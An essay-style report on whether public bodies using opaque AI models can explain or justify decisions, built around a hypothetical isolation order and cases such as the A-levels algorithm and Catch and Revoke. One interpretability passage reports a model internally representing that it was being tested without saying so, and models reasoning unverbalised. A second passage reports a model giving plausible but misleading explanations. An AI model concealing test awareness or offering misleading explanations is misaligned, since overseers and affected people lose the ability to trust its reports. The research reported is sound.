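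However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died again. The explanation is sensible in itself, so nobody could have discovered this inconsistency by reading it. The researchers found it by changing a fact that should have been irrelevant and running the model again. Lazar proposes the same method for checking that a system treats like cases alike.

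The woman could reasonably use explanations like these as a rough guide to which contacts the ministry considers risky. They are a much worse basis for an appeal, because she can't tell whether hers is one of the misleading ones.

### Accounts of a model's inner workings

Researchers can study the numbers inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into meaningful parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that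 Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Lindsey also worries that written reasoning will become less informative, because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. But the training doesn't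 explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the parts themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of what Cammarata examined had one main function, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. If this holds up, it would help auditors, but knowing what each neuron detects would not be enough to explain why thousands of them together produced one woman's score.

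A ministry that uses a large neural network can't currently promise a person a complete account of how the network reached its result. The ministry can offer partial evidence, some of it quite good, but an expert would have to interpret it.

### Reasons without a reasoner

Even a faithful explanation might not serve the purposes that reasons serve in law. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues compare technical explanations with those purposes and conclude that the explanations largely fail to improve decisions, help people contest them or respect people's autonomy, and serve only to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

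Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mainly argue that having to give reasons disciplines a human official but not a model, and that the explanation software typically runs after the model has produced its result. They also think that most technical explanations are only clues, which an expert has to investigate before anyone knows the real cause. They doubt that a machine can acknowledge a person's autonomy.

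Technical explanations can still make people more willing to accept a decision, which alarms Wasserman Rozen and colleagues. They cite evidence that language models can write convincing explanations of wrong answers. In the worst case, an explanation would not help the woman with her appeal but would persuade her not to make one. The "authority" it strengthens would then be mostly perceived legitimacy.

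This conclusion is too sweeping. A duty to explain can't influence the model, but it might influence the people who build it. If a ministry knows that it will have to tell people "we isolated you because you charge your phone after midnight", it has a good reason to remove that factor first. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence designers, but expect the effect to be small. They are also too pessimistic about appeals. Laypeople may struggle with a chart of Shapley values, but "if you had been outdoors, you would have had no alert" is easy to understand and gives the woman something to contest. Their criticism applies best to fluent explanations that nobody can check.

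Pasquale has a related worry about officials who rely on a language model for their reasoning. His example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. Pasquale fears that busy referees will sign whatever looks plausible. The mistakes could be hard to undo, because a court hearing a further appeal can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

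One could reply that judges have always let clerks draft their opinions. Pasquale answers that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text. This is his weaker argument, since a draft could be correct however it was produced, and a referee could check it.

Pasquale also answers that the law sometimes requires the decision-maker to do the thinking, however good the draft is. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred, a minister had relied on a summary of the representations he received. The judges held that his statutory duty to "consider" them required him to find out what was in them and apply his own mind to them. Pasquale thinks this duty covers the arguments that could decide the case, but doesn't require a minister to read every page of a 700-page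 submission.

It is hard to prove afterwards that someone didn't think. Pasquale mentions the legal scholar Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits", though Samaha has reservations about it, partly because of the cost. A cheap version might be to add a few drafts with deliberate errors to each referee's pile and count how many the referee signs.

The woman's case is worse than Nevada's, because a ministry that sends 30,000 orders in a weekend can't have someone spend even five minutes on each. If one model calculates her risk and another writes the letter, the letter may contain reasons that no person considered and that played no part in the calculation. They would be rationalisations after the fact, like the transport secretary's in *Overton Park*, but no official could testify about the real reasons.

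## Justifying the whole system instead of each decision

A ministry that sends 30,000 orders in a weekend may be unable to give each person a true and useful reason. It can still defend the programme as a whole by saying what it is for, how many healthy people it confines, and why the ministry thinks this is worthwhile. Some philosophers think public bodies mainly owe people this kind of defence, though they disagree about what would make one good.

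### Reasons that everyone could accept

One way to judge such a defence is by Rawls's standard of public reasons, meaning reasons that no reasonable person would reject. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) borrows David Estlund's example that a state couldn't use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the Pope had a direct line to God. The state could instead appeal to equal basic liberty or equality of opportunity, which arguably every reasonable person accepts.

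Binns thinks this idea fills a gap in the usual demand for accountability. A bank that refuses someone a loan might have to justify its scoring system to him, and face a penalty if the justification is inadequate, but somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Accountability would be a formality if the bank could apply its own standards, but if the customer's standards applied, someone who distrusts all statistics could object to even a fair and accurate system. Binns would therefore hold the bank to standards that all reasonable people could accept, both about what is fair and about what counts as evidence.

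The standard for evidence matters a lot for learned models. Being a woman is correlated with driving safely, for example, but doesn't cause it, so people can reasonably disagree about whether insurers should charge women less. The health ministry could defend its isolation orders by citing the widely accepted fact that long indoor contact spreads the disease. But it would struggle to defend isolating people because they charge their phones after midnight, even if the model was right that they fall ill more often.

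Binns thinks it can be possible to justify an opaque system as a whole, because a system's goal can matter more than how it works. For example, people may care more about whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results than about how it ranks them. But he suggests that if an organisation can say only that a neural network produced the decision, its justification may fail by default.

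One objection is that democratic legislation already reflects public reason, so there is no need to apply it again to each system. Binns replies that legislators can't foresee everything a system will do, and that having to defend a system forces its operators to state its goals and limits.

Stone and Mittelstadt's objection is more serious. Public reasons can rule out isolating people because of their religion, but they may not settle how many healthy people to confine. Somebody has to make that choice, and public reason gives ordinary citizens little role in it.

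### How explanations shift power

Zeynep Pamuk (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that Binns's approach treats citizens as passive recipients of justifications, when they should be able to challenge a system and punish the officials responsible for it. She judges explanations by whom they empower and finds problems with both counterfactual explanations and transparency.

Suppose a child protection agency uses an algorithm to identify children at risk, and tells a mother that she would have kept her child if she had given up alcohol and moved house. This gives her a way to get her child back. But she has little choice but to comply, and she can't tell whether the advice makes sense or why the agency chose those changes over others that might have worked. So the explanation also gives the state more power over her private life. Pamuk adds that it presents the problem as the mother's fault.

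Social workers also tell parents what to change. Pamuk thinks algorithms make this worse, because parents can argue with a social worker and an algorithm's requirements are less likely to make intuitive sense. Parents who comply also make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform.

The agency already had some of the power that this argument attributes to the explanation. If the agency said nothing, it could still take the child, and the mother would depend on it just as much without knowing what to do. An explanation adds to the agency's power mainly when officials choose which counterfactual to disclose and use that choice to steer her. Telling her about several possible changes, and letting her dispute whether they are necessary, would reduce this problem.

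The EU's AI Act requires developers and users of some AI systems to document how the systems work, and they can use methods such as SHAP and LIME to show which factors influenced a decision. Pamuk argues that this kind of transparency gives the public too much technical detail and too little help in understanding it. Officials often don't understand the systems either, so they rely on experts, who may work for the company that built the systems. These unelected experts then decide what to simplify and what to leave out.

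Pamuk doesn't want to abolish transparency, which she thinks accountability needs. She wants officials to add a system-level justification, a public defence of the system's purpose, design choices and social effects. She distinguishes five things that they could justify, which would raise these questions about the isolation programme:

| What officials could justify | A question for the health ministry |
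|---|---|
| The decision about one person | Why did this woman have to isolate? |
| The rule or algorithm | Why does a long indoor contact lead to an order? |
| What the system optimises | Why does it try to prevent infections, and not just deaths? |
| How, and how well, developers trained it | Which past contacts did they use, and how often is the model wrong? |
| Its effects on society | Do bus drivers get more orders than people who work from home? |

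In her view, counterfactuals and transparency mainly address the first two rows, and governments should concentrate on the other three. An official can explain why the programme tries to prevent infections even if nobody can explain how the model combines hundreds of facts into a score.

Pamuk thinks learned models effectively create new policies, with winners and losers, so governments should defend them as they would defend a budget, not just show that they obey existing law. In her view, officials may give partisan reasons, which Binns's approach doesn't allow. Lazar also relies heavily on explanations of the whole system, but he mainly wants the public to check procedures and authority, whereas Pamuk wants it to judge the results too.

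Her proposal still requires experts, because someone has to work out whether bus drivers get more orders, and most people can't check the statistics themselves. But once people have the answer, they can object to it without understanding machine learning.

### The A-levels algorithm

In 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel A-levels, the exams that largely determine which university a student can attend. An algorithm assigned grades using each school's past results, how its students ranked against each other, and past exam results in the subject. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

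Pamuk uses this algorithm to compare kinds of explanation, although it was not a learned model. Suppose nobody at a school has got an A in chemistry for years. If an algorithm repeated the school's past results, the best chemist there would get a B however good she was. A counterfactual about her class rank would be useless, because she is already top. A list of the variables would show her that the school's history mattered, but not whether using it was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

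To justify the system as a whole, the government had to say that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. It also had to say which schools would lose out and why these goals justified the loss. Pamuk says that the government did explain its choices this way, and that people could then see who was responsible. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

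So a justification can be useful even if the public rejects it. But it is hard to know how much this one contributed to the protests, because two in five students already had a reason to be angry.

Pamuk also argues that the algorithm would have met Lazar's criteria, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on legally protected grounds. But Lazar also wants systems to treat like cases alike, and the algorithm seems to fail that test, since two equally good chemists could get different grades because they went to different schools. Pamuk is right, though, that much of the anger was about the advantages of private schools, a political question that no check on procedure could settle.

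### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a learned model to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate in person. The model uses records from services such as mental health care, homelessness programmes, courts and jails to give each child a risk score. Staff combine this score with their own judgment.

The county was unusually open about the tool. It published much of its data and methodology, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Experts still disagreed about the results. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the model's predictions and concluded that staff had reduced those disparities by distrusting the scores. One critic argued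 that the tool discriminates against poor people.

Pamuk argues that this dispute was left to academics because nobody had justified the system as a whole. The designers promoted the tool as accurate and equitable, which hardly anyone would oppose, but didn't publicly defend the trade-offs behind it. Defending them would have required county officials to say how many needless investigations they would accept to find one more child in danger, what the tool had changed for different groups, and why it was fair to use records from services that poor families rely on more than rich ones. The affected families would also have needed a chance to respond.

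A public meeting can't determine whether a model is biased. Some of the experts' findings may be compatible, because a model can make biased predictions while the staff who use it make less biased decisions. The county and its residents, as well as researchers, should have a say in whether it is acceptable to rely on staff to correct the model.

### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and cancelling the visas of students it flagged. News outlets counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. According to Pamuk, officials first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. They gave the students no evidence and didn't say how they were using AI.

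Pamuk imagines telling a student that she would have kept her visa if she hadn't posted "from the river to the sea". Other students would learn to avoid certain phrases, which would suppress speech without showing whether the policy was justified. If the government instead published the phrases that counted most in its decisions, and these included verses from the Quran, people might suspect bias but still wouldn't know how to interpret the list.

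To justify the system as a whole, the government would have had to define "pro-Hamas" and "antisemitic" and say whose posts the developers had used as examples. It would also have had to say how many innocent students it would expel to avoid missing one supporter of terrorism, and how the policy affected different nationalities.

Litigation has since answered some of these questions. *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (N.D. Cal. 2026) sets out findings from an earlier trial about the campaign against campus protesters. Officials told analysts to review about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The trial judge called the review "essentially frictionless". The analysts received no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". They wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the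 names, and their superiors approved action against almost everyone the analysts referred.

So people, as well as an inscrutable model, had made important choices that nobody could defend. This supports Pamuk's view that explanations should cover the people around an algorithm, because a complete technical account of the AI tool would not have shown that analysts were working from an anonymous list without a definition.

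The evidence also complicates her worry about counterfactuals. Foreign writers at the student newspaper avoided whole subjects and asked it to remove old articles. A student known as Jane Doe stopped going to protests and deleted her main social media account, even though nobody had given her a list of forbidden phrases. People who don't know what is forbidden may censor themselves more than people who do, so a precise explanation might have reduced the damage, but the policy would still have been unjust.

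The courts have mostly ruled against the government. The judge in the earlier trial ruled the policy unconstitutional in September 2025 and set it aside in January 2026. The appeal is awaiting a date for oral argument, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a Knight Institute page by the lawyers who brought the case. In August 2026 the California court held that two provisions of immigration law are unconstitutional when the government uses them to punish protected speech. A senior official had agreed that one of the provisions allowed the government to revoke a visa for any reason.

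The role of AI is still in dispute. Three labour unions allege that the government uses it to monitor the social media accounts of visa holders and permanent residents. On 1 October 2026 a judge in New York refused to dismiss their case, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. He has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The government has also continued to revoke visas, and reported revoking 8,000 student visas during 2025, mostly over encounters with the police. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that further details are still unavailable.

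This case shows a weakness in letting officials justify systems with partisan reasons. A government could openly say it wants fewer critics of Israel on campus, and many voters might agree, but the students can't vote it out. Binns's approach would rule out that reason, however popular, because it conflicts with equal basic liberty. Pamuk wants political accountability to supplement challenges in court, and in this case much of the accountability came from the courts. It therefore seems best to combine the two views, using public reason to exclude some justifications and politics to choose among the rest.

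### A plain mistake about one person

Suppose the health ministry does everything Pamuk asks. It tells parliament what the isolation programme is for, how many healthy people it will confine and which jobs it will affect most, and parliament approves it after a long debate. The woman then gets an order because her phone was next to a patient's phone on Tuesday. But her sister had borrowed the phone, and the woman was at home.

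The ministry might reply that parliament knew there would be mistakes, but this is a bad answer when the ministry can find out who had the phone. It would be a good answer if she really had sat beside the patient and stayed healthy, because nobody could have known on the day that she would not fall ill. People accept that criminal courts will sometimes convict the innocent, but they don't think this is a reason to ignore a prisoner's alibi.

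She can use the system-level justification to contest the order. The programme is for people who were near a patient, so if she wasn't, the order is wrong by the ministry's own standard. But she can't make this argument unless she knows that the order is about Tuesday, and she won't learn that from any debate about the whole programme.

Political pressure is unlikely to help her either. Pamuk expects people to organise around similar treatment, as the A-level students did. The woman's order was mistaken because her sister borrowed her phone, and other people's orders were mistaken for different reasons. Even if they found each other, they might all agree that the programme is justified.

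A right of appeal would fill much of this gap if it came with some information about her case. She needs the date and time of the contact, the rule, and an official who can cancel the order after hearing about her sister. None of this requires explaining the model. If the ministry's records are correct but the model has misjudged her risk, an appeal is harder, and she may need independent evidence such as a test.

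Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, which they think matters more than openness about its inner workings. On this view, the ministry would have to justify the woman's own order as well as the programme. If it had to tell her, "You spent an hour beside an infected person on Tuesday," she could immediately reply that she hadn't.

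When people cannot appeal individual decisions, courts may disagree about whether they can challenge the policy behind them. A US statute bars courts from reviewing visa revocations except in deportation proceedings. In March 2026 Judge Saris allowed a challenge to mass revocations based on matches in a crime database, reasoning that the statute covers individual decisions but not the underlying policy, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* reported. In August another court held that the statute barred challenges to both the individual decisions and the policy, according to LAW.co's *Patel v. Rubio* (2026).

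Suppose the database confuses a student with a criminal who has the same name. Under Saris's reading, the student could challenge the policy in court, but she couldn't ask the court to correct her own record unless the government tried to deport her. If the court then upheld the policy, she would still have lost her visa because of somebody else's crime.

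## Two objections: accurate systems and unexplained human decisions

Suppose a government system confuses a student with a criminal who has the same name, and she loses her visa. She needs an explanation because the system is wrong about her. One objection is that people would have little need for explanations if the system were hardly ever wrong. Another is that officials can't truly explain their own decisions, so it is unfair to expect a machine to do so. Each objection holds for some public decisions, depending mainly on what people can test and on what the authority does to someone once it has the system's output.

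### Authority that rests on good decisions

Raz's theory of authority seems to support the view that accuracy is enough. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers with the service conception, which holds that an authority must be useful to the people it directs. Its central principle, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate if its directives help people do what they already have reason to do. If the health ministry judges the woman's exposure better than she can, it seems to pass this test without explaining anything.

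Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better for people to get the decision right than to make it themselves. A government might be better than most people at choosing their spouses, but it would still have no legitimate authority to do so. Isolation orders meet the condition more easily, because a wrong decision about whether to isolate can kill someone else.

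Raz's theory is built around good results, but it also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition that *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* examines. This condition fits his theory, because an authority is of little use to people who can't tell it from an incompetent one.

This condition doesn't require the ministry to explain its model. If an independent institute tested a random sample of people under isolation orders and published how many were infected, the woman would have good grounds for trusting the next order. Raz's theory therefore calls for publishing the system's track record more than the reasons for its decisions.

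*The Limits of Knowability* questions whether people can always establish even this much. They may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves, or to say what getting it right would mean. For example, tests could show how many people under isolation orders are healthy, but not how many healthy people it is right to confine.

The normal justification thesis also compares the authority's judgment with that of a particular person, so an order could bind one person and not another. If the woman's sister had her phone on Tuesday, the woman's own judgment about her exposure is more reliable than the model's estimate, however accurate the model is on average. But she can't know that she is an exception unless someone tells her the order is about Tuesday, so on Raz's theory she does have a reason to want an explanation.

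Some philosophers reject the theory as an account of government. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Brinkmann discusses Fabienne Peter's objection to theories that base legitimacy on facts people may have no access to. Raz's requirement of reliable beliefs partly answers Peter, but it doesn't answer people who think a government needs its citizens' authorisation as well as good judgment.

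### Evidence without explanations

The best examples of trustworthy decisions that nobody can explain come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, cites the philosopher Alex London, who argues from such cases that demanding an explanation of every automated clinical decision is misguided.

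Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but trials showed it was false. If a hospital chose a less accurate system for reading scans because doctors could follow its reasoning, it would miss cancers that a more accurate one would have found.

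*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable systems, partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate system can't help patients if their doctors won't use it.

A system is also only accurate at a particular task. One neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true, because hospitals typically sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A trial could in principle have revealed the same problem, but it would have required sending asthmatics home.

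The American administrative law scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that inscrutability does not legally bar agencies from using learned models responsibly. In their view, an agency can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining a model's purpose, design and basic functioning. This is close to the system-level justification that Pamuk wants, and it has the same gap, because an agency could explain all of this without telling a person that her own record is wrong.

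Taylor makes a more general case for judging automated systems by their results. She thinks an explanation of a decision should at least identify a "difference maker", the kind of fact that a counterfactual explanation picks out. But people often need to know the reason behind the difference maker too. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because he has never had a long-term loan. He may want to know whether the bank cares about past loans because they show that people are responsible borrowers, or only because rich people tend to have had them. Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for reasons, and compares it to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on your car.

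So Taylor recommends looking at the decisions' effects. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, that is enough to warrant a political response, even without an explanation of why it happens. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists think.

This is a good way to find harms that show up in statistics. It is much less useful to the woman, because she doesn't have the facts she would need to tell whether her own order was a bad outcome. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy or ensure fairness.

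The comparison with a tree also leaves out the ministry, which chose the model and the threshold and had reasons for both. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy", but points out that organisations often keep these reasons secret, and that it then makes sense to judge them by results. That is sensible advice for dealing with a secretive company, but a public body has a duty to give reasons and shouldn't be able to escape it by keeping them secret.

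### When people can tolerate opacity

In a draft paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) replies to the argument from accuracy that if good results were enough, people would have no complaint against a wise and benign dictator. Lazar thinks they have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since nobody authorised the dictator, whereas a parliament may have authorised the ministry's model and can vote to stop using it.

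Lazar has a better reply. He argues that the medical examples are convincing because they have three features that public decisions often lack. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients mostly want the same thing. He offers these features as a rough guide to when people can tolerate opacity.

Testing is often harder for public decisions than for treatments. If a judge jails a defendant before trial because a model predicts that he would commit another crime if released, nobody can find out whether he would have. Even when people can check predictions, they may learn little from a single accuracy figure. If one contact in 100 leads to an infection, a system that never orders anyone to isolate is right 99 per cent of the time.

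Trust and shared interests matter because tests never cover everything. A patient who knows her doctor wants her to recover can assume he would tell her if a new drug seemed to be failing. Someone under investigation for fraud can't assume the agency would tell her if its system seemed to be failing. She needs either an explanation or someone independent to check the system for her.

### People who supervise accurate systems

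Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that explanations matter even if people care only about outcomes. In high-stakes cases, an official usually sees the system's output and makes the final decision, so outcomes depend on how well the official and the system perform together.

People who decide with a system's help can do much worse than the system would alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the verdict of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time and let them reconsider. Participants were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system's help and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

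Other people trust a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters did worse with a system that was right 85 per cent of the time than with one that was right 75 per cent. Those with the more accurate system spent less time and made fewer clicks, which suggests that they had stopped paying attention. Officials who review a language model's draft rulings, as in Nevada's plan, could easily do the same.

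The evidence that explanations solve this problem is limited. Studies mostly find that feature attributions and counterfactuals hardly improve people's decisions. Buijsman points out that they also don't help people predict what the system will do, so he thinks they don't help anyone understand it. A few studies had better results with explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check.

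In an experiment by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave the rest explanations as well. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when it began to make more mistakes. Explanations seemed to reduce the risk of such overreliance.

One could conclude from the hotel reviews that the ministry should remove the official instead of adding an explanation, because the system would have been right 86 per cent of the time on its own. This is a serious objection where tests are reliable and mistakes do little harm. It is less convincing for isolation orders, because the woman knows things that aren't in the model's data, and someone has to be able to act on them.

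Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes. People can only argue against the reasoning behind a decision if they know it, and developers can fix a fault more precisely if they know its cause. A system with readable reasons might therefore overtake a more accurate one that nobody knows how to improve. But developers can also improve an opaque model by retraining it on its mistakes, so this advantage varies. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still gives better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

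He recommends using opaque systems for tasks in which nobody has to explain their output. One health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Everyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it. Another system suggests which tests would help a doctor decide whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results.

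The health ministry could similarly use its model to decide whom to test for the disease, and isolate only those who test positive. The positive test would justify the order, so nobody would need to explain the model. But quarantine is partly meant for people whose infection doesn't show up yet, and some of them will infect others before they test positive. So this solution works better for diseases that tests can detect before people become contagious.

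### Officials who can't explain themselves

People often don't know why they made a decision. A loan officer may favour well-dressed applicants without noticing. Judges try to ignore hostile news coverage of a defendant, but research suggests it affects them much as it affects jurors. Neither influence is likely to appear in the reasons they give.

Lazar discusses an objection based on this kind of evidence and cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who suspect a double standard for AI and human decisions. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could produce a full explanation of its decisions, although no judge could explain how her brain weighed the evidence in a trial.

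The objection is that machines should give the kind of explanations that people give each other. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice better than a complete record of her brain activity would. Similarly, a car insurer can tell a driver that he would have got its lowest rate if he had driven less at night, and he doesn't need to see the numbers inside the model.

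Some philosophers defend a "symmetry thesis", on which it matters what was decided and why, but not whether a person or a machine decided it. If an overworked doctor phones a patient and tells him that he needs heart surgery without explaining why, he has the same complaint as a patient who gets this news from a computer. These philosophers think both patients have a right to reasons, because without reasons they can't make important decisions about their own lives. So we can remove a double standard by demanding more explanation from officials instead of less from machines.

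This would be expensive. Taylor points out that a right to explanation calls for far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. She doesn't think this refutes the right, but it does mean the case for it has to be very strong.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) agrees that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do. He concludes that if a decision needs an explanation, a learned model shouldn't make it. In his view, the explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know this, programmers can write the rule themselves, which makes the learned model redundant.

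This seems to be a mistake, because people can know which facts should count without knowing how much weight each should get. Epidemiologists may agree that the ministry can consider the length of a contact, the distance and the ventilation, and still need a model to learn how these combine. An explanation could show whether the model also used something unacceptable. Robbins's conclusion fits benefit decisions better, since legislation often specifies both which facts count and how much.

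Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that automated systems should be more transparent than people. One possible reason is that one system can affect many people. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. But a supreme court also affects millions of people with one ruling, so it seems fairer to demand more transparency from any decision-maker with this much influence, whether human or automated.

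Another reason is that machines make unfamiliar mistakes. Tesla's self-driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car on the motorway. A lifetime's experience of how people go wrong would not have helped anyone predict this. So there is a good case for testing machines more thoroughly than people, though this isn't the same as requiring more explanation of their decisions.

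### Private motives and public records

Lazar answers the charge of a double standard by arguing that legitimacy doesn't depend only on what an official was thinking. Officials can explain a decision by pointing to the procedure, the evidence, the stated rationale and their authority to decide, without analysing their private motives.

Suppose a tax inspector dislikes a man because of his sports car, looks into his finances and finds that he earned twice what he declared. Her report won't mention the car, but anyone can compare his bank statements with his tax return. The records can support the tax bill even though the inspector had a bad motive for looking.

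A good record doesn't expose every abuse. If an inspector investigates only people she dislikes, each of her reports might look perfect, and the problem would show up only when someone compared them. This kind of bias is easier to test for in a model, because investigators can rerun it with one fact changed, which they can't do with an inspector.

A ministry that uses a learned model can keep most of the record that Lazar describes, including the data, the model version, the threshold and the name of whoever approved them. The rationale is harder to record. The inspector's report contains evidence that supports the tax bill no matter who wrote it. A risk score of 0.20, however, supports an isolation order only if the model is right, so an official who has only the score can't give an independent reason for the order.

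### A tax audit, a medical scan and an isolation order

Lazar's three conditions give different results for different uses of an opaque model:

| | Can people test the outcomes? | Is trust warranted? | Do the two sides want the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to audit for tax | Yes, if the agency also audits some people at random | It depends on the agency's record | No |
| Reading a medical scan | Yes, through biopsies and later check-ups | Usually, in a good health system | Mostly |
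| Ordering someone to isolate | Partly, by testing people with and without orders | It depends on who runs the system | Only in part |

In the tax audit, the agency and the taxpayer share few interests, since the agency wants money that the taxpayer would like to keep. Yet opacity is fairly easy to tolerate here, because the model's output only determines where an inspector looks. The taxpayer owes nothing until the inspector finds evidence, which the taxpayer can see and dispute. Under Robodebt, the calculation became the debt without any such stage. This suggests that, in addition to Lazar's three conditions, it matters whether the output starts an inquiry or settles the result.

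Both objections therefore largely succeed for audits. Human inspectors also choose cases on hunches, and a model that wastes fewer innocent people's time is an improvement. But being audited is unpleasant even for people who owe nothing, so the agency should check whether the model keeps choosing the same kinds of people. Taylor's focus on outcomes suits this check well.

The objections are most convincing for medical scans. Buijsman describes a Swedish breast cancer screening study in which an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The system and the remaining radiologist assessed each scan independently, and women went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. This detected more cancers with less work. A woman whose scan the system flags doesn't need to know why, because the follow-up tests will show whether she has cancer, and she can refuse them. She would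 have more reason to ask for an explanation if a hospital with too few beds used a model to decide whom to treat, because the hospital's interests could then conflict with hers.

The isolation order is a harder case. Researchers can test people under orders to find out how many are infected, but they also have to test people without orders to learn how many infections the model misses. Early in an epidemic, they may have done neither. It also matters who runs the system, because patients have long experience of doctors, while few people have any way to judge a security agency that tracks phones.

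The woman and the ministry both want to stop the disease, but a needless order keeps her at home for two weeks and does the ministry very little harm, while a missed infection may embarrass the ministry. The ministry therefore has a motive to isolate too many people. Unlike the patient, the woman can't refuse.

If independent tests show that the model confines fewer healthy people than any readable rule would, that is a good reason to use it without explaining how it weighs the facts. The tests don't justify hiding which contact the ministry means, because naming the contact doesn't make the model less accurate.

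The ministry would not be holding the model to a higher standard than a person if it disclosed the time of the contact. A human contact tracer may be unable to say why one contact worries her more than another, but she can tell the woman that the call is about Tuesday afternoon, and the woman can reply that her sister had the phone then.

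## Whether explanations make people accept decisions

If the health ministry tells the woman when her contact took place, she may be more willing to stay at home. Researchers have mostly tested for this effect by showing people invented decisions and asking how fair or trustworthy they seem, so the results concern perceived legitimacy.

### Reasons in official letters

For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each participant read about three public decisions, on an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student's application for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others read that the decision was fully automated.

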